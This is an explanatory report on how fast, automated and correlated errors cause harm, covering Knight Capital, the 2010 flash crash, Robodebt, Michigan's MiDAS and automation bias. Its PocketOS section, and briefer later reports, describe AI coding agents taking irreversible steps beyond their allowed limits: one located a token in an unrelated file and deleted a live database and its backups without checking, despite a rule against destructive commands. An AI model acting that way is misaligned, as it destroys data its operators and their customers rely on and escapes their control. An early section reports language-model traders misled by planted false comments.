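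Ross and colleagues found that shared behaviour can also be useful. They simulated a market for a single asset, with some traders run by a language model and others buying and selling at random. The asset's true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. When the model-run traders received an accurate signal, the price followed the true value more closely as their share of the market grew.

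The researchers then added eight comments to every round, all claiming that the signal was 25% to 30% too high and telling the traders to use a lower figure. When models ran all the traders, the gap between the price and the true value rose to five to seven times its baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders moved the price in the right direction 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

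This test was extreme because every trader saw the same false comments in every round and none of the traders were human, though humans might have believed the comments too. But it shows that the same tendency to act alike can help or harm, depending on the information the traders receive. A good record in ordinary conditions is therefore weak evidence of how similar agents will behave when they all receive the same false information.

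### How does one error lead to the next?

Correlated errors have a common cause, but one error can also set off others. The sociologist Charles Perrow studied such chains in *Normal Accidents*, published in 1984 after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He argued that serious accidents are rare but inevitable in systems that are both complex, so small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw, and "tightly coupled", so a failure in one part can spread quickly to others.

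The encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* describes a tightly coupled process as one that can't wait, has steps that must happen in a fixed order, works by only one method, and has little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so engineers can understand a failure even if they can't contain it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because it can find a substitute for an absent teacher and can delay or withdraw a mistaken decision.

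At Three Mile Island, according to Scharre, moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. The backup cooling system should have taken over, but somebody had left one of its valves closed, and a repair tag hid the warning light. As the pressure rose, a relief valve opened and then failed to close, letting cooling water escape. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one, and over half the reactor core melted.

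The operators reacted promptly, but they didn't know what was wrong, and some of their actions made things worse. Wiener described this danger in 1960. Correction time includes the time people need to understand a fault and to act on it. Complexity makes a fault take longer to understand, and tight coupling allows more damage in the meantime.

AI agents can make a loosely coupled process tightly coupled, leaving less time to catch an error between steps. Suppose an agent misreads an order for 10 machines as 1,000. In an ordinary office, the order might wait overnight for a buyer, who would probably question it. If other agents handle purchasing, payment and delivery, each can act as soon as the one before it finishes, and the company may have paid for 1,000 machines within a minute. Only the first agent made a mistake, so a more accurate payment agent could still pay for all 1,000.

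Perrow concluded that society should abandon or drastically redesign some systems with catastrophic potential. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) calls the claim that accidents are inevitable too pessimistic. It argues that Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, adding backup parts, which makes a system more complex. Designers can also simplify the system or loosen its coupling. Air traffic control, for example, divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft well apart, so a controller has time to correct a mistake before two planes collide.

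A chain of failures doesn't usually end in catastrophe either. *Accidents, Normal* cites a US government count of 17 chemical releases in 20 years that could have been as deadly as the 1984 disaster in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. None was, because the other conditions for a disaster, such as a large population nearby with no warning, were missing. This offers some reassurance about the average failure, though it depends partly on luck.

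Loosening the coupling usually reduces efficiency. Planes that fly farther apart use more airspace, and a company that holds every large order overnight loses some of the speed it bought the agents for. The company notices the delay every day but benefits from it only when an order is wrong.

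## What happened when fast systems acted on a mistake?

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a stockbroking firm in New Jersey, lost more than $460 million because a technician had not updated one computer. The firm then handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its software sent orders to the exchanges automatically, and the fault lasted about 45 minutes.

### How Knight Capital's software lost count

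The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the loss. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces it to a program called SMARS, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. For an order of 1,000 shares, it might send ten orders of 100 and then stop.

SMARS still contained an old feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used a counter to determine when an order had been filled. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. The move broke Power Peg, but this had no effect while the feature was switched off.

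In July 2012, Knight prepared SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and used the same setting that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July, Knight installed the code in stages on the eight servers that ran SMARS, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written rule requiring a check.

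When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the reused setting switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working counter. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders had been filled, but did not pass this information to SMARS. From 212 customer orders, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of about 19,000 trades per order and 1,500 trades a second.

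Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in the other 74, so it had to buy them back. These positions cost the firm about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of all trading, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have and some got better ones.

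### Why didn't anyone stop it sooner?

Knight had a warning well before the market opened. From 8:01 a.m., its systems sent a group of employees 97 automatic e-mails that mentioned SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. They had 89 minutes to find the fault before the market opened at 9:30, about twice as long as the faulty trading lasted, but nobody knew there was a problem to look for.

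When the market opened, senior employees saw large positions building up in an account for trades that the system couldn't match to a customer's order. Knight had set a $2 million limit on that account, but nothing enforced it. The monitoring program didn't display the limit, raise automatic alerts or block further orders, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. If the $6.65 billion of unwanted positions built up at a steady rate, they would have passed the limit in less than a second. That is too fast for any employee to react but not for software, and Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

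Knight's engineers tried to find the cause while SMARS went on trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Undoing the latest change is often a sensible response to a sudden fault, but here it let new orders activate Power Peg on those servers too. Like the operators at Three Mile Island, the engineers acted promptly without knowing what was wrong. They could have disconnected SMARS from the market without first finding the cause, and the SEC found that Knight needed clear guidance on when to do so.

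The SEC concluded that, without appropriate controls, the speed of automated trading "can turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". As a rough comparison, a clerk who lost count in the same way and sent a new order every ten seconds would have made 270 trades in 45 minutes. Knight lost an average of about $115 per trade, which would put the clerk's losses at about $31,000. The actual loss would probably have been lower, because 270 trades would hardly have moved the market. The clerk might also have questioned why one customer needed so many shares.

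The original mistake was ordinary, and a second technician could have caught it with a simple check. It became a disaster because Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those coming in, and nothing to shut SMARS down when it malfunctioned. Knight had reason to look for such gaps after a smaller accident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used leftover test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system but didn't consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. The SEC (2013) imposed a $12 million penalty, which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

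### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Two years before Knight's failure, trading programs from many firms reacted to one another and caused a much wider fall in share prices, although none of them had malfunctioned as SMARS did. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large US companies dropped by nearly 1,000 points, then recovered quickly and closed 348 points down. The main account is a joint report by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarises it at length.

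The fall began in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. An investor who owns shares can sell E-Minis as a hedge, because the seller gains if the index falls. That afternoon, investors were already nervous about Greek government debt, and offers to buy E-Minis had fallen by more than half since the morning. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge its shares.

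The joint report didn't name the company. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) said it was widely reported to be Waddell & Reed. The company said that it was one of perhaps 250 firms trading the contract that day and that it had not intended to disrupt the market.

The company set its program to target sales of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High volume usually means there are plenty of buyers, but it can also mean traders are reselling the same contracts to each other. Much of the volume that afternoon came from high-frequency traders, who use programs to buy and sell rapidly and try not to hold much at any time. They bought some of the company's contracts and soon resold them, and each resale counted as new volume.

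If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the selling program offers 900 in the next. If high-frequency traders pass the same contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 50,000, it offers 4,500, even though no new long-term buyer has appeared. The falling price had no effect on the program, though it might have made a human seller wait. Other traders spread the fall to the stock market by buying cheap E-Minis while selling shares.

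| Time on 6 May 2010 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The company starts its selling program |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 contracts they had recently bought, and the E-Mini falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls a further 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange halts E-Mini trading for five seconds |
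| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and soon begins to recover |
| About 2:51 | The selling program finishes |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back at normal prices |

### What the five-second pause did

An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, designed to stop a cascade of falling prices, triggered the halt. During the five-second halt, selling pressure eased and more buyers came forward. In June, CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said the pause gave the market a chance to find buyers at a crucial time.

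We can't tell from a single event whether prices would have kept falling without the pause. But the timing is striking, especially because the company's program kept selling. It sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and the other 40,000 in roughly six minutes after the lowest point, while prices were rising. The program's orders therefore weren't enough to cause a collapse when buyers were present.

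Other pauses made things worse. Many trading firms had set their systems to stop if prices moved too far, and many of these systems stopped at about the same time. Staff then had to check whether the data were wrong and how much risk their firms could take. Some firms went back to trading by hand but couldn't keep up with all the shares they usually traded, and a significant number withdrew completely.

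Some orders for shares could then be matched only with "stub quotes", which firms set far from the market price when they must quote a price but don't want to trade. As a result, some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Each firm had a good reason to stop trading, but when many stopped at once, the remaining investors had almost nobody to trade with. The exchange's pause avoided this problem because it stopped buyers and sellers at the same time.

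The exchanges and the brokers' regulator later cancelled over 20,000 trades whose prices were at least 60% above or below those at 2:40 p.m. This undid the most extreme errors, but it did not help an investor who had sold shares at half their earlier price.

### What caused the flash crash?

In October, CME Group (2010) objected to the joint report's emphasis on one seller. It said the 75,000 contracts were a genuine hedge and made up only 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume, and less than 9% of volume during the sale. These percentages are weak evidence that the sale had little effect, because the program was set to sell at 9% of volume, so its share would be close to that however much it sold. The total volume also included the contracts that high-frequency traders were passing back and forth.

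A better comparison leaves out traders who resell within minutes. Between 2:32 and 2:45, longer-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than longer-term buyers bought. The program's 35,000 contracts were enough to account for that gap.

*The Flash Crash*, a study of the E-Mini's detailed trading records, found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and traded in the same way as on the three previous days. It also cites a survey in which over 80% of US retail financial advisers mainly blamed an overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading. The finding about the traders is compatible with the joint report, because behaviour that is harmless when there are plenty of buyers can speed up a fall when there are few. It also means that the firms' records from earlier that week would not have revealed the danger.

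Deliberate manipulation may have contributed too. The CFTC (2015) accused Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in the UK, of helping to create the conditions for the crash by "spoofing", or placing orders he intended to cancel. According to the CFTC's *Release Number 7480-16* (2016), Sarao admitted manipulating the E-Mini on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010. The admission doesn't establish how much of the fall he caused. After the charges, CME Group (2015) still held that the futures market had not caused the crash. In the statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) had concluded that there was "no one culprit", which remains the most plausible reading.

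In the previous year, the mutual fund company had sold at least as many contracts using a mixture of manual trading and programs that took account of price, time and volume. The first 75,000 contracts of that sale took more than five hours, so the sale on 6 May was at least 15 times as fast. The market and the instructions also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of speed. But at the slower pace, staff would have had time to see the price falling and hold back the rest of the order.

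The decision to hedge was reasonable, and the program had permission to sell. The main fault was that the program's instructions did not take price into account. The E-Mini's automatic trading halt worked, but individual shares had no common halt until regulators introduced one that June.

### What do these cases show about AI?

SMARS and the company's selling program followed rules that people had written and were not learned models, so these cases provide no evidence about how often AI systems make mistakes or how well calibrated they are. SMARS sent its orders without assigning any probability to their being right.

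An exchange fills a valid order whether it comes from forgotten code or a language model's guess. After an error, the decision rate, the correction time and the chance of cancelling the trades therefore matter just as much with AI. The feedback and simultaneous withdrawals in the flash crash could also occur among AI agents that respond to one another's trades.

AI agents also differ from SMARS in ways that make them harder to contain. SMARS could do only one thing, so Knight could have protected itself with a limit on orders. An agent with access to files and a command line can combine tools in ways its operators didn't plan for. Its behaviour may also vary from one attempt to the next, so a successful test is weaker evidence of how it will behave later. However, a general-purpose model may recognise that an instruction makes no sense, which SMARS could not do.

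### PocketOS: a database deleted in nine seconds

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings, payments and customer records for car rental firms. The company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote on X the next day that the deletion happened "yesterday afternoon" (*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The AI Incident Database, a public record of reported harms from AI, gives the same date.

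The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it encountered a mismatched login credential. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

To delete the volume, the agent needed a token, a string of characters that works like a password for software. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it also gave permission to delete data. The volume turned out to hold the live database and its backups, and the agent deleted both with a single command. Railway's system didn't ask for confirmation. According to Crane, this took nine seconds.

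When Crane asked why, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. This reply, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of what led to the deletion, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation for its mistake without any reliable record of the cause. The command is better evidence because it shows that the agent took an irreversible step without checking first.

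The agent's reply also quoted a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user requested them. Git tracks changes to code, so the rule as quoted didn't literally cover databases, though its purpose was clear enough. Crane argues that such instructions are only advice to a model, and that the systems the model connects to must enforce the limits.

On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild newer records from payment histories, calendars and e-mails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the missing data.

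### Railway's account

Railway's engineers had already built an undo feature, but the agent's command bypassed it. According to Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account, customers who deleted a volume through the company's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion. The agent used an older API that deleted volumes immediately. Its command came with a valid token, so Railway's system treated it like a command from any other customer's software.

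The data still existed because Railway kept separate "disaster backups" at another site, though the deletion made PocketOS's backups look unavailable on its website. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, restored the data within 30 minutes of finding out. Leib dates this to Sunday, 26 April, while Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) shows Crane's announcement dated 27 April, possibly because of a time zone difference.

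The repair took half an hour but came about two days after the deletion. Crane says he alerted Cooper and another Railway manager publicly on X within ten minutes, and that Cooper replied. Neither company's account fully explains the delay. Nobody could have interrupted the deletion, but a faster response from people who knew about the disaster backups could have prevented much of the disruption.

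Crane and Railway also disagree about whether customers could limit a token's access. Crane wrote that every Railway token gave full control and that customers had spent years asking for narrower ones. Abdelwahab replied that customers could restrict tokens to one workspace, project or environment, but admitted that the process made it easy to create a token with more access than necessary. Abdelwahab describes no way to limit what an ordinary token can do within those areas, such as letting it change domains but not delete data. A narrower token that covered the live environment might therefore still have allowed the database to be deleted.

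Some critics blamed Crane for giving the agent too much access. Information Age reports that Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it". In practice, an agent that can read a file containing a token has whatever access the token gives. But Crane could hardly have judged the risk without knowing what this token could do.

Railway soon extended the 48-hour undo window to deletions made through its programming interface and delayed the deletion of backups. If these changes had already been in place, the same agent could still have made the same guess with the same token, but Crane could have reversed the deletion.

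### Would a person have done better?

PocketOS lost its data to one wrong command, whereas Knight sent millions of unwanted orders. A person who sent that command would have lost the data just as quickly, so deciding more slowly would not alone have reduced the damage once the command was sent. It might have prevented the command, however, because a person who had to look for a token and work out how to delete a volume would have had several minutes to reconsider or ask Crane.

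Abdelwahab argues that people understand the difference between a test system and a live one and stop to ask for help after a mistake, while agents tend to keep going. This is plausible, but Abdelwahab gives no figures, and people don't always stop either. Knight's engineers left a faulty system running and spread the fault to seven more servers.

Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI", but the agent's decision, the token's permissions and the lack of an undo window all contributed. An undo window would probably have been the best protection, because it would have worked whatever caused the deletion. Better judgement by the agent would have prevented this error, but no model is reliable enough to make backups unnecessary.

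### Later deletions by AI agents

A similar mistake had a worse outcome three months later. Antipov (2026), in the Russian-language *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups saved only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly erased the finished edit of a whole season. News reports like these can't show how often agents destroy data, because the many sessions in which nothing goes wrong don't make the news.

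In September 2026, a developer claimed that the coding agent Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* attributes the claim to a Reddit post that is no longer online. Fadilpašić (2026) covered the deletion two days later in *'I broke something'*, but that article is not independent confirmation, and the developer's account is the only source for the figures.

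If the account is accurate, the agent deleted about 468 files a second. People can also delete thousands of files in seconds by choosing the wrong folder. This deletion lasted long enough that someone could have interrupted it. If the rate was steady, stopping it after ten seconds would have saved about 43,500 of the files.

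## What happened when governments automated wrong accusations?

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used a largely automated process, publicly known as Robodebt, to reclaim welfare benefits from people it believed it had overpaid. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The average demand was about A$4,100.

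Speed alone can't explain why Robodebt ran for more than four years, because lawyers, staff, tribunals and journalists all noticed the problem in that time. Knight Capital's software, by contrast, malfunctioned for 45 minutes, which was too short a time for its engineers to find the cause.

### How averaging created false debts

Australian benefits depend on income in each fortnight, which claimants had to report. The tax office's records covered longer periods, often a whole year. Robodebt divided the tax office's income figure evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the claimant had reported.

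Suppose a worker earns A$2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights of a year, or A$26,000 in total, then loses the job. The worker claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reports earning nothing in them. Averaging the A$26,000 over the year assigns A$1,000 to each fortnight, so the worker appears to have hidden A$13,000 of income while on benefits. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight (a simplified rule), the system calculates an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in total, even though the worker owes nothing.

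Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits don't. Peter Whiteford, who studied averaging for the public inquiry into Robodebt, pointed out on Austaxpolicy that it works particularly badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't line up.

That inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, reported in 2023. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, officials rarely used averaging before Robodebt. When they did, they usually had the claimant's agreement and other evidence that the income had been steady.

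Robodebt stopped relying on that evidence and instead sent people a letter asking them to confirm or correct the tax office's figures by a deadline. If they didn't reply, or couldn't supply enough payslips or bank statements, the system treated the averages as correct and issued a debt. The government could then take the money from tax refunds, bank accounts or future benefits. Some reviews went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so people had to find payslips from jobs they had left years earlier.

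Under Robodebt, the government treated a person's average income as proof of a debt, rather than as a reason to ask the person about their income. In 2021, the court declared debts invalid if they relied only on averaged tax data, with no other evidence that the person had earned a steady income.

### The warnings

Before Robodebt began, the department that ran it had evidence that averaging did not give reliable amounts. Its 2014 analysis found that just over 95% of the debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts calculated manually, though some of the differences may have been small.

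| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Government lawyers advise that averaging may not be consistent with the law | Officials remove the references to averaging from the proposal that goes to Cabinet |
| Mid-2015 | About 60% of people in a pilot don't respond | Officials drop a written briefing for the head of the department |
| 2016 to January 2017 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raises concerns with managers and then the head of the department | The head of the department doesn't engage with them |
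| Up to May 2017 | About 29 tribunal decisions reject averaging as a basis for debts | The government neither changes the system nor appeals to a court |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that parts of the process are unlawful | The government stops relying on averaging alone about two months later |

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, also examined the system in early 2017 and concluded that it was operating lawfully. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled that investigation, and that another had misled the department responsible for welfare policy while officials were preparing the proposal for Cabinet in 2015. It concluded that four other people it investigated had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

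The public argument in 2017 was partly about a misleading statistic. The department said that about 80% of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt, and critics called the other 20% an error rate. But a person who didn't reply could also end up with a debt, so the 80% included people who had merely failed to prove that they owed nothing. Even a system that accused people at random could have a high rate if few of them replied.

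### How long the repair took

The government began refunding the money in July 2020. It also agreed to pay A$112 million to settle a class action. The Royal Commission then uncovered documents about what officials had known, which led to a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including legal and administrative costs. The judge in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) noted that individually assessed claims should be paid by the end of July 2028, 13 years after Robodebt began.

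Refunds could not undo all the harm. The judge referred to many documented cases of people whose deaths were connected to a Robodebt, and the new settlement covers people close to them who developed a psychiatric illness as a result. The government had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

### Michigan's automatic findings of fraud

Michigan automated a more serious accusation, fraud. In October 2013, its Unemployment Insurance Agency replaced a 30-year-old mainframe with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, according to Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017). Until August 2015, MiDAS could issue fraud findings against workers without human review.

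A federal appeals court described the workers' account of the process in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). MiDAS looked for mismatches between workers' claims and employers' records. In one method, it spread three months of a worker's earnings evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt did with fortnights. A worker who had truthfully reported no income in some of those weeks could then appear to have lied. MiDAS sent the worker a questionnaire and could automatically find fraud if the worker didn't answer within ten days.

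A mismatch in earnings can't establish fraud even when the figures are right, because fraud requires intent and people make honest mistakes. A worker's failure to reply is also poor evidence, because the worker may not have seen the accusation. The Michigan AFL-CIO's *Auditor General Hits Snyder on Screw-Ups in UI "Robofraud" & Veterans Home*, a trade union federation's account of a state audit, says that the computer sent messages to obscure online accounts. The Michigan League for Public Policy, an advocacy group, says that the notices didn't explain the finding, and that some workers learned of the accusation only when the state took money from their wages or tax refunds.

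The penalty could be four times the disputed benefits, so a worker accused of wrongly receiving $3,000 could owe $15,000, including repayment. An agency spokesman acknowledged in InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system* that some of the claims dated back to 2007.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed its fraud findings, and early results varied from batch to batch. The Associated Press (2017) reported a 93% error rate in a first group of computer-made decisions, while the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported that the agency had reversed about 47.5% of the cases reviewed so far that year. The agency's final figures, from August 2017, separate the findings that MiDAS made alone from those that involved staff.

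| Who made the finding | Findings of fraud | Share wrong | Wrong findings (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| MiDAS with some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| **All** | **62,784** | **70%** | **44,100** |

Workers could appeal, but the appeals system couldn't keep up. The backlog of cases waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to the state audit, as reported by local television station FOX 17 (2016). Even in cases that didn't involve fraud, judges sided with the agency only 21% of the time.

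In February 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency settled a federal lawsuit by agreeing to make its new practices binding (*Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017). A separate class action for damages, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, began in 2015. The Michigan Supreme Court let it proceed in 2022, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year.

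### Why accusing became cheaper than answering

When an official has to investigate each case, the cost of their time discourages weak accusations. Suppose an investigation costs an agency $200, and a certain type of case has a 5% chance of revealing a $1,000 debt. The agency can expect to recover only $50 per case, so it has no financial reason to investigate. If it can send an automatic letter for $1 instead, it has a financial reason to pursue the same cases.

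Automating the letters doesn't reduce the work of answering them. If the agency sends 100,000 of these letters, it spends $100,000, and 95,000 of the recipients owe nothing. If each of those 95,000 people needs five hours to find old payslips, contact former employers and wait on the phone, together they need 475,000 hours to clear their names, or more than 200 years of full-time work.

The gap grows if the agency treats silence as an admission. Suppose 60% of the people who owe nothing don't reply, as in Robodebt's pilot, and the agency charges each of them $1,000. It then demands $57 million from people who owe nothing and $5 million from people who do. A more accurate system would bring in less money, an incentive that resembles the one Kalai and colleagues found in benchmarks that reward guessing.

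In both countries, the burden of proof had moved to the accused. Australian officials had previously needed evidence that a person's income was steady before relying on an average, but under Robodebt the person had to prove that it wasn't. People with several short jobs were often the least able to do this because they needed records from the most employers, and their averages were also the most likely to be wrong.

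Even a successful appeal could be expensive. An advocate for Michigan workers told FOX 17 that people took time off work and travelled to hearings, only to have their cases dismissed when they arrived. An agency that drops its weakest cases at the last minute avoids a ruling against it, but by then the worker has already paid most of the cost of the appeal.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people affected by automated decisions be given a clear way to seek review and an explanation in plain language, and that the rules be published so that independent experts could examine them. These measures would help people answer accusations, but they wouldn't make it any harder to send careless ones.

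### Confidence in the machine

Robodebt did not estimate how likely its figures were to be right. It calculated the same average income, A$1,000 a fortnight, for a person with a steady job and for one who had worked only half the year, and the result did not show which figure was reliable. The department was confident enough in the averages to act on them without checking them.

An institution can be overconfident even if its software is well calibrated. Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability of fraud to each of 1,000 claims, and 600 of them are fraudulent. The model is perfectly calibrated, but if the agency penalises everyone on the list, it punishes 400 innocent people. The agency can measure its calibration by checking a random sample of its decisions by hand. Counting successful appeals isn't enough, because many wrongly accused people never appeal.

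In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a model that learned from past claims to score new ones, and officials checked the claims with high scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model treated a lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, and that officials received no explanation for a high score. They therefore had little basis for questioning the score, even without automation bias, the general tendency to accept a machine's output.

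Averaging harmed people with irregular incomes through a rule that anyone could test with a calculator. The Dutch score also directed suspicion at particular groups, but neither the parents nor the officials could see how. The score didn't determine how much parents had to repay. Under the law as officials and courts then applied it, a parent could lose a whole year's benefit over a small mistake. The scandal affected tens of thousands of parents, and the Dutch government resigned over it in January 2021.

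### Were law and policy to blame?

Some people would say that the software only carried out bad decisions by officials and politicians, and for Robodebt the evidence for this is strong. The system did what its designers intended, and officials concealed from Cabinet that the plan relied on averaging. In its response to the Royal Commission, the Australian Government placed ultimate responsibility on ministers of the former government.

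Staff also ran the process manually for the first year, and the online system didn't begin full operation until July 2016. In 2017, the department again required a manual step before the system calculated a debt by averaging, but the debts remained unlawful because the averaging rule itself was wrong.

The cause is less clear in Michigan. Gongwer, a political news service, noted that the state had never really said whether MiDAS malfunctioned or people had given it the wrong criteria for fraud. But staff involvement didn't prevent errors there either, since 44% of the findings involving staff were wrong.

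The Michigan figures allow a rough estimate of how many wrong findings the lack of human review added. If the 40,195 findings that MiDAS made alone had been wrong 44% of the time, about 17,700 would have been false instead of 34,200. The difference of about 16,500 is 37% of all the wrong findings. The comparison is not controlled, because staff may have handled different kinds of cases. The estimate also assumes the same number of accusations, although the agency might have made far fewer if staff had needed to investigate each one.

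Law and policy explain why the Australian debts were invalid and why they continued for so long, but they don't fully explain why so many people received them. Robodebt was sending more than 20,000 notices a week by Christmas 2016, according to the Law Society Journal. Automation applied one bad rule to all these people, so the errors in their debts were correlated. It also removed the officials who might have noticed that a particular debt made no sense.

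### Was speed the problem?

Neither system was fast by the standards of automated trading. Robodebt affected about 270 people a day, or 433,000 in total, and MiDAS alone made about 60 findings of fraud a day. Even if each Robodebt calculation had taken an hour instead of a fraction of a second, enough computers could have produced the same number of letters, and the recipients would have been no better off. A limit on the number of letters would have helped more, especially if it had matched the number of cases staff could investigate properly.

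The main difference from Knight in the harm formula is the correction time. Knight was losing its own money, so it had every reason to stop as soon as it understood the fault. The Australian government collected money from its errors, at the expense of the people it accused. The department paused the system in January 2017 to fix problems with how it worked, but later switched it back on, still using averages, and continued for more than two years.

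## Can a fast error be caught or undone in time?

Many organisations plan to catch AI errors by having a person check the system's work, but noticing an error is harder than it sounds. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), drawing on industrial plants and aircraft cockpits where machines ran the process and people stood by for emergencies.

### Why people are poor at watching machines

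According to Bainbridge, designers automate a task because they think people are unreliable, then leave people to handle whatever the machine can't, including taking over when something goes wrong. Taking over needs more skill than normal operation, but operators who only watch get no practice. Medical Economics describes doctors who used AI during colonoscopies and became less proficient themselves.

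Operators also need time to understand what is happening. Bainbridge noted that people who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who takes over suddenly has to act on very little information.

Experiments on attention have shown that after about half an hour of watching a display on which almost nothing happens, even a highly motivated person no longer notices changes reliably. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can detect changes instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails.

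A person can't check a computer's decisions as they happen if the computer makes them faster than a person could and takes more factors into account. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Operators can follow the details only if the computer works at their pace and by methods they understand, even when that is less efficient.

### How often do people accept wrong advice?

Psychologists divide automation bias into two kinds of error. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine didn't report it, and a commission error when they follow a wrong instruction from the machine. Skitka measured both with a simple flight simulator in *Automation*, a report for NASA, and later published the study in 1999.

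Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights, during which they had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge moving into the red. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce six events and recommended the wrong response to another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their other instruments were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it, and followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. They still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.68, because the aid helped with the routine events.

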